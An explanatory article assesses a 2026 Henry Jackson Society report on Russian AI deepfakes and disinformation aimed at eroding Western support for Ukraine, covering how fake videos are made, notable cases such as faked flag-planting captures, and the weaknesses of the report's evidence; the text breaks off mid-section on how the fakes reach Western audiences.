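# The Henry Jackson Society's 2026 Report on Russian Deepfakes and Western Support for Ukraine

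## What does the Henry Jackson Society's report say?

*Russian Disinformation About Ukraine: How the Kremlin Targets NATO Countries with Lies* is a 2026 report by Michael McManus, research director of the Henry Jackson Society, a foreign-policy think tank in London. It covers false and misleading material about Ukraine that Russia spreads in countries belonging to NATO, the North American and European military alliance. McManus argues that Russia, under sanctions and with its army struggling, has come to rely on this material, including videos made with artificial intelligence (AI), to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

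Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine has kept fighting with weapons, money and intelligence from Western governments, which have also imposed sanctions on Russia. Ukraine has no ready replacement for this support, and the governments that provide it answer to parliaments and voters. If enough voters in Germany, Poland or Britain came to think that the help was wasted, or that Ukrainians did not deserve it, their governments could cut it, giving Russia an advantage that its army has not won.

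The society promoted the report with an online event moderated by McManus. Smart Thinking's *Russian disinformation about Ukraine* (2026), an entry on a site that lists think-tank events, gives the date as 14 April 2026. The Henry Jackson Society's event page, *Russian Disinformation About Ukraine*, lists as speakers Darren Lilleker, a professor of political communication at Bournemouth University, and Marina Miron, a visiting researcher at King's College London. Smart Thinking also lists Nina Jankowicz, who wrote *How to Lose the Information War*. According to the Henry Jackson Society, McManus has worked in politics and international relations for nearly 20 years and spent part of that time in Brussels advising Members of the European Parliament on trade and aid deals, including assistance packages to Ukraine.

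Most of what follows rests on *Russia weaponising AI deepfakes in grey zone warfare to shatter Western support* (2026), a news story describing the report's findings in some detail, which EJ Ward of the British radio station LBC published on 26 April. McManus's own six-sentence summary on the society's website gives the thesis and the motive, and lists deepfakes, AI and social media as the means. The one figure, the examples and the recommendations come from Ward alone. Neither text identifies a dataset, a counting method or a source, though the full report may. Ward calls the report a "landmark study" and quotes no outside researcher or Russian official, so Ward reports the society's findings without testing them.

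### The basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Ivanov (2026), in *Governing the Machine*, another Henry Jackson Society publication, defines misinformation as content that is false but not intentionally deceptive. Ward lists the claim that Ukraine is a "Nazi state" among the most persistent false claims in McManus's report. A Russian official who repeats this knowing it is false is spreading disinformation, while a pensioner in Leipzig who repeats it believing it is true is spreading misinformation. Forces News, a British military news service, defines disinformation more narrowly, as information that people or states deliberately spread knowing it is untrue. That definition leaves out some deceptive content, such as a true report of one crime by one refugee, repeated for weeks as though it stood for all refugees, which may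 deceive without containing a false sentence.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. The clearest examples in Ward's account are videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers who express fear or anger, or refuse to fight. In a passage on AI-generated content, Ward also mentions fabricated clips about Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, but does not explain how they were made.

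A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, for example by cutting real footage, labelling it falsely or mistranslating the speech in it. Ward reports that in many cases the makers altered genuine images and videos or took them out of context, and taking them out of context is a cheap fake by any definition. Forces News lists deepfakes and cheap fakes as separate tactics in its account of operations against Ukraine's neighbour Moldova. The distinction matters because software that looks for traces of AI will not flag a real video of an explosion that has been labelled with the wrong country and year.

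The grey zone is hostile state activity that stays below the level likely to bring a military response. Ward's earlier story on Russian hacking, *Russia's hackers have the UK in their sights as the Kremlin steps up cyber war*, described the same strategy of keeping pressure just short of the threshold at which NATO might respond directly. NATO's members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but a forged news bulletin is not an armed attack, so disinformation falls easily within the grey zone.

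Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the European Union's term for manipulative information activity by foreign actors. It excludes domestic disinformation but covers manipulative conduct even when the content is true. A report on the website of the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, describes modern Russian FIMI as an effort to undermine trust in democratic institutions as well as to spread falsehoods. According to Ward's description of McManus's report, for example, coordinated accounts often push opposing viewpoints at the same time to inflame a dispute. Each post might contain nothing false, but the accounts would still deceive readers by hiding that one operator runs both sides.

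### The claims

McManus's summary on the society's website makes three claims:

- Russia has spread lies about Ukraine, its leaders and its people, with the help of deepfakes and AI, and much of this activity takes place on social media.
- The goal is to weaken Western support, which would isolate Ukraine from its allies and leave it more vulnerable.
- Russia has leaned into disinformation as a "coercive tool" while it struggles with sanctions and military reversals.

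Ward repeats all three, with "grey zone" tactics as the name for what Russia has turned to, and attributes five more to the report:

- Russian disinformation aimed at NATO countries doubled in early 2023.
- Activity increases when Russia is under heightened pressure, for example after Ukrainian military gains or after new Western sanctions and support packages.
- The fakes return to a few subjects, chiefly Zelensky, Ukrainian refugees and Ukrainian soldiers.
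- The threat will grow as AI improves, because the public will find it harder to tell real material from false.
- The erosion of trust in information could ultimately weaken support for Ukraine.

The material about Zelensky accuses him of drug use, corruption and luxury spending. The stories about refugees circulate in countries such as Poland and Germany and use invented accounts of violence and welfare abuse to portray Ukrainians there as criminals or a burden on the economy. Other items imitate reports from trusted Western news organisations. Unlike the rest, the soldier videos are aimed directly at Ukraine, according to Ward. The report's researchers say these videos are meant both to lower morale among Ukrainians and to convince people abroad that Ukraine is struggling to keep up its war effort.

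"Coercive" is an odd word for much of this. Coercion ordinarily means that one state harms another, or threatens to, until the other changes course. A false story about a president's spending does not itself harm the British government. It can only work by changing what British voters and politicians believe, which is closer to persuasion or sabotage. The word may come from McManus's parallel work on hacking, where an attack on a transport system does cause direct harm. The distinction matters because a coercive campaign should show up in what governments do soon after an attack, while a persuasive one should show up first in public opinion.

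Ward describes two ways a fake could reduce support for Ukraine, without distinguishing between them. In the first, people believe the lie. A Polish voter, for example, hears that refugees cheat the welfare system, believes it, and turns against a government that takes them in. In the second, people encounter so much false content that they stop believing anything and no longer trust governments, media or public institutions. Belief in particular false stories should rise in the first case but need not in the second, since someone who has stopped trusting video will presumably distrust a Russian fake as well as a genuine Ukrainian video. General distrust could weaken support for Ukraine, or it could make people more cynical without changing their support. The last claim on the list depends on distrust weakening support, and Ward does not explain why that is more likely.

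### Description, cause and prediction

The report's claims need different kinds of evidence because some describe what Russia has done, some explain why, and some predict what will follow. McManus could be right about the fakes and wrong about the reasons for them, or right about both and wrong about their effect.

The report's claims about individual fakes are the easiest to check. Ward cites an analysis which found that the makers of some soldier clips had stolen images of Russian social media users and altered them to look like Ukrainian troops. Ward does not say who did the analysis, but anyone with a clip and the original photograph can test the finding. If the face belongs to a man with an old account in Russia, the clip is fake, whatever one thinks of the people who pointed it out.

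A claim about totals is much harder to support. To count disinformation, a researcher must first choose a unit: false stories, the articles that carry them, the posts that share the articles, or the people who see the posts. These counts can move in different directions. If ten thousand automated accounts repost one forged video, that is one story but ten thousand posts. "Doubled" also needs a baseline, because doubling since the last months of 2022 is different from doubling since the weeks before the invasion. Researchers must also monitor the same channels throughout, or the count will rise simply because they are looking in more places. An archive of debunked stories, for instance, grows faster when fact-checkers hire more staff.

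Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an operation. A Polish blogger who dislikes refugees may publish the same story a Russian agency would have written, yet have no connection to Moscow. A count of Russian activity that includes the blogger also measures hostility to refugees.

Ward reports the doubling in disinformation without saying what was counted, what the starting number was or how the material was attributed to Russia. A news story or a six-sentence summary might well leave these out, but the society does not always omit such details. Its web page for McManus's *Catching Sandworm*, a companion study of Russian cyberattacks, states the study's hypotheses and names its data source. A reader cannot yet tell whether the doubling reflects a large change in Russian conduct or a small change in a small number, so it is best treated as a lead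 to follow up until those details are available.

The explanation that Russia turned to disinformation because of its troubles needs even more evidence. Ward writes that the doubling came precisely as the Kremlin was trying to compensate for its reversals, but there are several other possible explanations for that timing.

People of every opinion post more about Ukraine when there is news, such as a Ukrainian advance or a new aid package. Russian outlets would then publish more falsehoods in the same week that everyone else published more of everything, even if nobody in Moscow had decided to step up the effort. Looking at the false share of all posts about Ukraine, as well as the number of false posts, would help to separate a deliberate increase from a general one. Offensives, sanctions and weapons deliveries have also followed one another so closely that an analyst who finds a rise in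 activity and then looks for a trigger will almost always find a plausible one shortly before it. A stronger test would name the triggers beforehand and compare the weeks after them with the weeks that had none. It would also look at where the fakes went. If Germany announced new weapons for Ukraine and the fakes then increased in German but stayed level in Spanish, that would be decent evidence of a response.

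It is also unclear how much of a turn this was. Ivanov, writing for the same society, says Russia was already investing heavily in manipulating online debate during the rise of social media, long before the sanctions and setbacks that followed the 2022 invasion. This is compatible with McManus's explanation, since a state can increase an old activity under new pressure, but only a change in the campaign could be evidence for it. The causal argument therefore rests rather heavily on the one figure for early 2023 and on the wider pattern that Ward reports without numbers.

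McManus states without qualification that the goal is to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The content of the fakes makes this a reasonable inference, since it is hard to see what else a story about a corrupt Zelensky, written in English or German, would be for. Internal plans, instructions to contractors or testimony from people who did the work would be better evidence. Even proof that Russian officials ordered a campaign to reduce support for Ukraine would not show that support fell.

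Ivanov's claims on this point are more cautious than the headlines about McManus's report. She acknowledges that the exact impact of Russian disinformation on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election is still disputed. She also judges that Russian propaganda about the invasion was largely ineffective among Ukrainians, and often backfired, because it contradicted what they had lived through. This gives some reason to doubt that the soldier videos do much to morale inside Ukraine. Voters in other countries have no such experience to check the videos against, so this doubt does not apply to Western audiences.

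The report's predictions are its least precise claims. Ward says the threat will grow as AI becomes more sophisticated, but gives neither a date nor a measure. If "threat" means the supply of convincing fakes, the prediction is close to certain, because the tools have improved every year and cost less. If it means damage to support for Ukraine, the prediction is less certain. Better fakes would have to reach people who were not already hostile to Ukraine, those people would have to believe them or lose trust because of them, and the change would have to be large enough to show in votes or budgets.

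Ward writes that the erosion of trust "could ultimately weaken" support for Ukraine, while the headline over the story says Russia is using deepfakes "to shatter" it. Readers should hold McManus to the weaker claim, which is also the only one that Ward attributes to the report. But no opinion poll could refute a claim that something could happen eventually. A testable version would have to be a little more specific, for instance that people who see the fakes become less willing to send aid than similar people who do not.

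### The three remedies

In the summary, McManus promises an account of how Western countries "can and must react" but does not say what they should do. Ward lists three recommendations: stronger coordination between Western allies, greater investment in detecting manipulated content, and better public awareness. Ward's story does not include a budget for them or name an institution to carry them out.

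The three recommendations address different parts of the problem. Detection addresses deepfakes and altered footage, but can do little about a genuine clip with a false caption or about accounts that argue both sides of a question. Coordination makes sense if the same operators move from country to country, so that what analysts learn in Warsaw is useful in Berlin a week later. Public awareness is meant to help once a false item has reached someone, but it could also damage trust, which is one of the report's own concerns. People who often hear that any video may be false could become harder to deceive, or they could simply become more likely to dismiss true videos. The recommendation, as Ward relays it, covers both general warnings and teaching people to recognise particular tricks, which is a different task.

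### The Henry Jackson Society

A group of Cambridge academics and students founded the Henry Jackson Society in March 2005. The group included the historian Brendan Simms and Alan Mendoza, now the society's executive director. They named it after Henry M. Jackson, a Democratic US senator who supported New Deal policies at home and firmly opposed the Soviet Union. The society later moved to London. It is a registered charity funded by private donors and grant-making organisations. In 2025 it had ten staff, 18 volunteers, an income of £1.13 million and expenses of £1.18 million. In 2014 it gave up running secretariats for parliamentary groups because the rules required bodies doing that work to disclose their corporate donors, which it declined to do. *The Times* reported in 2017 that the Japanese embassy in London was paying it £10,000 a month for a campaign against China. Between 2015 and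 2017 the British Home Office paid it more than £83,000 for a report on British connections to Islamist terrorism.

Ivanov's report reproduces a statement in which the society describes itself as working across party lines for the principles and alliances "that keep societies free". Its founding principles call for liberal democracies to help other countries become liberal and democratic, and for the United States and Europe to keep strong armed forces. Early signatories included the Conservative Michael Gove and the Labour MPs Gisela Stuart and Denis MacShane. The journalist Michael Allen described the society in 2006 as a non-partisan meeting place for the centre-left, the centre-right and independents. Critics put it firmly on the right and often call it neoconservative, meaning that it favours using Western power, including military power, to spread democracy. In November 2025 Mendoza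 left the Conservative Party for Reform UK, a party to its right, and became Reform's chief adviser on global affairs. Some of the harshest criticism concerns the society's work on Islam. Matthew Jamison, one of the founders, wrote in 2017 that he was ashamed of his part in the society and accused it of demonising Muslims.

The society openly advocates for Ukraine. In an earlier paper for the society on cybersecurity, reported by Kyiv Post, David Kirichenko urged the West to assist Ukraine and learn from its experience. McManus argued in an opinion piece for LBC that Russia must lose its confidence that NATO will not respond seriously to cyberattacks. LBC presented that piece alongside Ward's news story on the same study, so the station that reported McManus's findings on disinformation had already given him a platform for his policy views. Ivanov's report carries a notice that its views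 are the author's and not necessarily those of the society or its trustees, but the notice does less to distance the society from those views because Ivanov is its director of research.

The society's advocacy doesn't make any particular claim in the report false, and an organisation that cares about Ukraine has good reason to learn a lot about Russian methods. But advocacy can affect what an organisation studies, which of several defensible figures it emphasises, and how strongly it words its conclusions. The society wants Western governments to do more, and a large, growing and deliberate threat is a better argument for that than a clumsy one with little effect. Any errors are therefore more likely to be overstatements, and the report's dramatic, vague claims (the doubling, the growing threat) need more evidence than its specific ones. The admission that many fakes use genuine images taken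 out of context is somewhat more credible because it fits poorly with a story about sophisticated AI.

The society has misidentified a channel at least once. In 2018 it confused Huda Television, a British Muslim educational channel, with an Egyptian station of a similar name, and in 2020 it paid the British channel damages. A single case is weak evidence about McManus's work, but the mistake is relevant because disinformation research depends on correctly identifying who runs a channel.

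### Responses

No reply to the report from Russian officials or published assessment of it by other researchers has come to light. On 18 February, before the report's April launch, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026), a Russian newspaper in exile, reported that Russia's Justice Ministry had added the society to its list of "undesirable" organisations. The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Designates Memorial Rights Group's Swiss and German Successors 'Undesirable'* (2026) reports that the same week's additions included successors of the human rights group Memorial, a research organisation on the Russian Arctic and Japan's International Cooperation Agency. The designation bars an organisation from operating in Russia. People affiliated with it face up to four years in prison, and those accused of organising its activities face up to six.

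OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, records the reason for the listing as unknown in its entry *The Henry Jackson Society*. The law allows the authorities to list foreign and international organisations that they regard as a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security of the state. They have used it against hundreds of organisations, including The Moscow Times and Novaya Gazeta Europe. The listing shows that the Russian state regards the society as hostile. It came too early to be a response to McManus's report, and it has no bearing on whether the report is accurate.

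## How are the fake videos made?

In March 2022, weeks into the full-scale invasion, a video on a Ukrainian news channel's website seemed to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. Hackers had broken into the site to post it, according to Lero's *First ever study of wartime deepfakes reveals their impact on news media*, an announcement from an Irish software research centre. The centre's researchers write in The Conversation's *Deepfakes in warfare* that the ticker on the channel's live television feed also carried the false news of a surrender.

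Naffi, a researcher at Laval University in Quebec, calls the fake crude and notes how quickly people debunked it. Its poor quality is probably only part of the reason it failed. The Lero team point out that most Ukrainians knew the war was not over. A smoother video would have faced the same problem. A national surrender is a bad subject for a fake because almost everyone it concerns can soon check whether the fighting has stopped.

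Later makers have mostly avoided this problem by showing strangers or minor public figures in places where few viewers can go. Francesco Cavalli, who founded the deepfake-detection company Sensity AI, told Euronews that people used to fear one fake video of a president, but now there are thousands of videos for smaller audiences, and no single one has to go viral (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*).

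Not every wartime deepfake serves Russia. Lero also lists a fake Vladimir Putin announcing peace with Ukraine, and video game footage that people passed off as proof of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a mythical fighter pilot. Relabelled game footage is a cheap fake, made without AI, so a count that includes such clips will overstate how much AI matters.

The makers of the current fakes clone voices, redraw mouths, replace faces and generate whole scenes from written descriptions. They often combine these techniques in one video.

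### A cloned voice over real footage

A voice-cloning program uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers to turn text into speech. From a sample of one person's speech, the program extracts a numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, accent and rhythm. The user then types a script and gets a recording of it in that voice. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for journalists covering the 2024 elections, cites an estimate by Hany Farid, a media forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, that a single minute of speech could be enough, with tools that cost five dollars a month. By that estimate, a lecture posted online would provide enough material to clone the speaker's voice. The guide also describes a clone of the actor Stephen Fry's voice that pronounced German and Dutch words Fry had never said, in his own accent.

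The simplest way to use a cloned voice is to keep the speaker off screen while the voice plays. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes videos that do this. Each shows a real academic giving an introduction, then cuts to other images while a clone of the academic's voice continues, arguing for example that the West should stop arming Ukraine or that Ukraine should give up territory. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, examined the videos in late 2024 with Bot Blocker, a project that tracks Russian bot accounts and had discovered the campaign.

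One of the academics was Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol. In the fake video, Hutton starts to talk about folklore. A portrait of Zelensky then replaces him on screen, while a clone of Hutton's voice describes Zelensky as a vampire who feeds on the lives of his soldiers. The Insider and Bot Blocker found the original recording, which is about folklore and vampires but never mentions Zelensky or Ukraine. The university analysed the clip at The Insider's request and confirmed that it used AI. Hutton said that the political statements were not his. His denial and the original recording make this finding more secure than most about deepfakes.

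Hundreds of accounts on X reposted each clip, but the accounts had very few followers and many looked stolen, so the reposts may have reached hardly anyone. The clips seem aimed at a Western audience, since the demands concern Western weapons, money and sanctions. The accounts posted in English and, for the first time since Bot Blocker began monitoring them, in Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian and Thai.

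BBC News reported a similar case in February 2026, in which someone had put a false voice over real video of a professor at King's College London. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, told the BBC that such campaigns offer a degree of "plausible deniability" that Russian state broadcasters such as RT do not (RUSI, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, 2026).

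The makers don't alter the picture, so investigators won't find badly faked mouth movements. The best clue is the edit, because the speaker disappears from view just before the political content begins. The audio may also have flaws, but background music can hide them, as the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact warns in an article about an unrelated fake of the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

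A synthetic voice is useful even when it doesn't imitate a real person. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes a joint investigation with BBC Verify into thousands of TikTok videos in seven languages that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. Their Russian producers used AI narration with neutral accents. This mainly made the videos harder to attribute, because an accent is a common clue to where a speaker comes from.

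### A redrawn mouth

Lip synchronisation requires a real video of someone talking and a new soundtrack, which may use a cloned voice or an actor's. A program trained on ordinary footage to match mouth shapes to sounds redraws the lower part of the face in each frame to fit the new words. The eyes, clothes, studio and channel logo remain genuine. Footage of a newsreader who faces the camera and barely moves is nearly ideal.

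Ukrinform's *Deepfake about alleged assassination attempt on Macron in Kyiv* describes a fake of this kind, made to look like an excerpt from the French news channel France 24 in which a presenter reported a plot to kill Macron in Kyiv. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, noted that the presenter's lips did not match the words and that the area around the mouth flickered. A detection service classified the audio as computer-generated. French speakers on X had already remarked that the presenter's pronunciation and tone were odd. Ukrinform also cites the poor picture quality, which is weaker evidence because many genuine clips are blurry.

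The audience is easier to identify here than in most cases. English, French, German and Italian accounts spread the video on X, though pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and Russian media also shared it. Ukrinform reports where the video was shared but gives no view count.

The fakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers in August 2026 probably belong here too. Pro-Kremlin channels on Telegram, a messaging and broadcasting app, circulated videos in which the two appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that the clips received about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That summary says face-swapping and lip synchronisation tools have both become easy to use, but it doesn't specify which the makers used or how NewsGuard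 established that the videos were false. Lip synchronisation is the likelier guess, because there is a lot of footage of politicians speaking to a camera.

gen-ai.news judges that the makers wanted to weaken support for the war inside Ukraine. The 130,000 views are a modest figure for that purpose. One person can account for several views, and the followers of pro-Kremlin channels are presumably not the Ukrainians whose minds most need changing.

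### Replaced faces and generated soldiers

Face replacement puts one person's face onto video of another. The maker films an actor or takes existing footage, then supplies pictures of the new face. The program separates the expression and head angle in the footage from the features that make the face recognisable. It then rebuilds the new face with the original expression and head angle and blends it into the frame. Mistakes tend to appear at the edges of the face, such as along the jaw or under a helmet strap, and when a hand passes in front of it.

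Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien show one example, a video in which supposed Ukrainian soldiers say they have heard nothing from their command. Sensity identified it as a face swap. Ward reports for LBC that clips of soldiers were built from images of Russian social media users. The makers may have used the same technique, but they could also have animated still photographs. In either case, the stolen photograph is the best evidence.

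Some makers of fake videos hire or persuade people to act in them. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake claiming Ukraine 'mobilizes' men with mental disorders* describes a TikTok video in which people off camera mock a supposed recruit who seems mentally unwell. According to Ukrinform, the makers staged the scene, altered it with AI and added an AI-generated soundtrack.

A text-to-video model generates a scene from a written description. It needs no actor or existing footage, though the user can supply a picture or clip to guide the result. The model learns from a very large number of captioned clips what usually appears with words like "soldier" or "trench". Most such models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, each bringing the video closer to the description. The model produces what such scenes tend to look like but does not reliably keep objects consistent,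 so a flag may change shape or a person may vanish. There is also no original recording to find, whereas in the Hutton case the original was the best evidence.

AI-generated videos of soldiers had become common by November 2025. Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* describes social media videos of young men in uniform who weep, panic and plead for help after Ukraine has supposedly mobilised them. In the same month, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) recorded a wave of TikTok clips of Ukrainian troops surrendering en masse near the eastern city of Pokrovsk. The OECD entry is an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, and it credits the finding to the Center for Countering Disinformation, part of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council.

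Another generated clip shows a soldier panning a camera across a trench full of dead and wounded men. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe it as widely shared and say Sensity's forensic analysis identified it as AI-generated. A Facebook page called Soldatska Pravda ("Soldier's Truth") posted the video with the largest reported audience on 7 May 2026. In it, a generated soldier who has not been home for two years asks why he should sacrifice himself while others build "a third house on the French Riviera". The Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press reported over 915,000 views. A TikTok video of a fictitious rabbi who says draft dodgers should lose their citizenship had 557,000.

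These people do not exist, so none of them can come forward as Hutton did. Investigators depend more on visible errors, software and patterns across many clips. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos*, for example, reports the Center for Countering Disinformation's description of street interviews in which every passer-by is gloomy about the war and every clip looks the same. The Center says detection tools confirmed that all of them were AI-generated. It is part of a government at war, so its findings are more credible when someone outside that government confirms them.

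### Where does the figure of 1,000 videos come from?

The Ukrainian news reports *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* (Kyiv Post) and *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* (Ukrinform) give a much larger total for videos of this sort, stating that researchers identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos. Both took the figure from the Center for Countering Disinformation, which had cited Sensity. The figure originally comes from Sensity's report *The Role of Deepfakes in Cognitive Warfare*.

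Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, who interviewed Cavalli, instead write that Sensity found more than 1,000 "similar videos" across social media and identified a core dataset of 60 manipulated with AI. This most naturally means that Sensity established the use of AI in only those 60, and that the rest merely resembled them. But Sensity may also have considered all 1,000 synthetic and chosen 60 for close study. The Center's version is correct only on the second reading, and Cavalli's remark about "thousands of synthetic videos" also fits that reading better.

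Sensity identified 60 AI-manipulated videos within a larger group of more than 1,000 similar ones. It is unclear whether that total includes reposts. Sensity says the clips usually start on TikTok or Telegram, posted by new or anonymous accounts, and that people repost them on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube once they attract attention.

Sensity is also not neutral. It sells deepfake detection, and its report *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* says the findings come from a year of work alongside "the intelligence community inside and outside Ukraine". This doesn't make the 60 identifications wrong, but it means that Sensity's agreement with the Ukrainian government is not fully independent confirmation.

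### Towns that Russia had not captured

Russian soldiers were faking the capture of territory before they had AI. *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, explains the practice of "flag planting". A few men slip between Ukrainian positions, unfurl a flag for a drone camera at the edge of a village, and then flee or, more often, die. The Russian side presents the footage as proof that it controls the place, and AI can now generate such footage without putting soldiers at risk.

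It is also more sophisticated than the videos of weeping conscripts, because the makers often add an artificial man with a flag to genuine drone footage of the town. An analyst who compares the streets and roofs with satellite pictures will find that the location is correct. This method, called geolocation, has been a standard way to verify war footage, but here it confirms only that the background is real.

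The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research organisation that maps the fighting, collected 35 suspect videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Bern (2026) explains that ISW distinguishes "suspected" footage from footage that commercial software has assessed as altered. The software flagged at least 10 of the 35 videos as altered with high confidence. ISW suspects the others because of visible flaws and what it knows about the front line. The software linked the altered footage to two public text-to-video models, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and planned to end developers' access in September. Bern expects this to push Russian makers towards Seedance or other models. Bern also warns that suspect footage increasingly gets past the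 detection software, although visible errors remain common.

In late July a Russian Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers posted drone footage of a soldier with a flag and announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that GeoConfirmed, a project that verifies war footage from public sources, matched the background to the area but noticed that first the soldier and then the flag vanished from the picture for no reason. Another researcher compared the frame with a satellite image and calculated that the man was three metres wide. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState showed the settlement as fully under Ukrainian control.

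GeoConfirmed called this the first case of AI being used to simulate a capture, but the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had already raised suspicions about flag videos from Kostyantynivka, a town in the Donetsk region, in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026*. According to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*, ISW had described such clips even earlier, in May.

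The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) describes a similar video, which the Financial Times examined in November. The video, circulated by Russia's Ministry of Defence, shows a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya. Ruslan Leviev, head of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group that works from public sources, pointed out that the flag suddenly switches position, as though its opposite edge were fixed to the pole. He ruled out video compression or a camera fault as the cause. Ukrainian forces still held their lines there nearly three weeks after Putin had announced the town's fall.

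AI is only one of the methods. In September a Russian source posted a cheap fake, old footage of a serviceman in the town of Svyatohirsk with a new voiceover. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Conflict Intelligence Team attributed one old video and one AI-altered video of the town to the Ministry of Defence. The fakes also no longer show only flags. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that ISW identified a clip of 15 November, supposedly of a Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka, as AI-doctored.

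### Which fakes are meant for Western audiences?

Only some of these videos relate directly to McManus's argument, which is about Western support. Nobody outside the operations has published the makers' instructions, so researchers infer each video's intended audience from its language, platform and message.

The cloned academics and the false France 24 report are plainly meant for foreigners, as are the celebrity deepfakes that Euronews (2026) examined in February, which included an invitation to a "flash mob against Zelenskyy" on Hollywood Boulevard. In July 2026, social media users in Poland saw AI-generated videos of Polish soldiers criticising Ukraine, the European Union and their own government. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026) reports that experts at NASK, a Polish cybersecurity institute, and at Ukraine's Center for Countering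 Disinformation linked the videos to Russia. They are the clearest case of someone adapting the soldier format for voters in a NATO country.

The fake videos of lawmakers and gloomy street interviews seem to be aimed at Ukrainians. They could also affect Western opinion indirectly, if people abroad came to think that Ukraine itself wanted to stop fighting.

The intended audience for the videos of Ukrainian soldiers is harder to identify. Ward describes them as aimed directly at Ukraine, with a secondary purpose abroad. Yet most of the Pokrovsk surrender clips had captions in foreign languages, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering'*, so foreigners may have been their main audience. Sensity AI argues that makers adapt the same basic story for Ukrainian troops, Ukrainian civilians and the Western public. Soldiers see encirclements and officers who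 lie to them, civilians see testimonies in Ukrainian or in dialect, and Westerners see exhausted men and underage recruits whose cause looks hopeless. This is plausible, but it is Sensity's interpretation of the content. A clip of a crying soldier would suit all three audiences, and its caption is easy to change.

The false captures have a fourth possible audience, the Russian army's own commanders. Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, told the Financial Times that individual combat units make these videos on their own initiative. Commanders are under pressure to report advances. One Russian pro-war channel described a commander who hid his losses by sending flag videos to his superiors, until someone noticed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. In December the Russian command reportedly removed a regimental commander for presenting AI-altered videos as evidence of advances,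 according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). ISW could not tell whether the report was true or whether this was an isolated case.

Bern, also of ISW, calls the same footage part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. The two views are compatible if units make the videos for their own reasons and the Ministry of Defence, which has reposted several, finds them useful. That differs somewhat from McManus's account, in which the fakes are a tool for turning Western opinion, because many of them may have started as officers' attempts to please their superiors.

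The fake videos can still matter in the West. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four videos of flags in Kostyantynivka that were suspected or assessed to be AI-altered, while Putin was greatly exaggerating Russian advances there. Putin's aide Yuriy Ushakov said that Putin emphasised the town's capture in a call with Donald Trump on 4 July. Bern does not claim that Trump saw the videos. If the false claim of capture influenced American policy, it could have done so through what Putin told Trump, without changing public opinion.

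## How do the fakes reach Western audiences?

In June 2025 a fake report attributed to Al Arabiya, a Saudi news channel, claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. Fact-checkers refuted the story within days. In 2026 journalists obtained an internal report in which the campaign's operators had added up its views. Researchers can therefore compare the public posts with the operators' own account of them, which makes the apartment story unusually easy to trace.

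### The Burj Khalifa apartment

*Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes a report on the finished campaign rather than an order for it. A file on another campaign gives some idea of what an order looks like. Norway was due to host the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, near Oslo in June 2025. A chat user with the alias "Edward Bernays" circulated a specification for a campaign against it. The campaign was meant to provoke a political scandal and damage Norway's reputation, and one suggested story was that fears of illegal migration would keep out delegates from developing countries. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, reports that the operators instead spread a story about an environmental disaster in a river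 near the venue. The planners apparently chose the target and the intended effect but left the makers some freedom to choose the lie.

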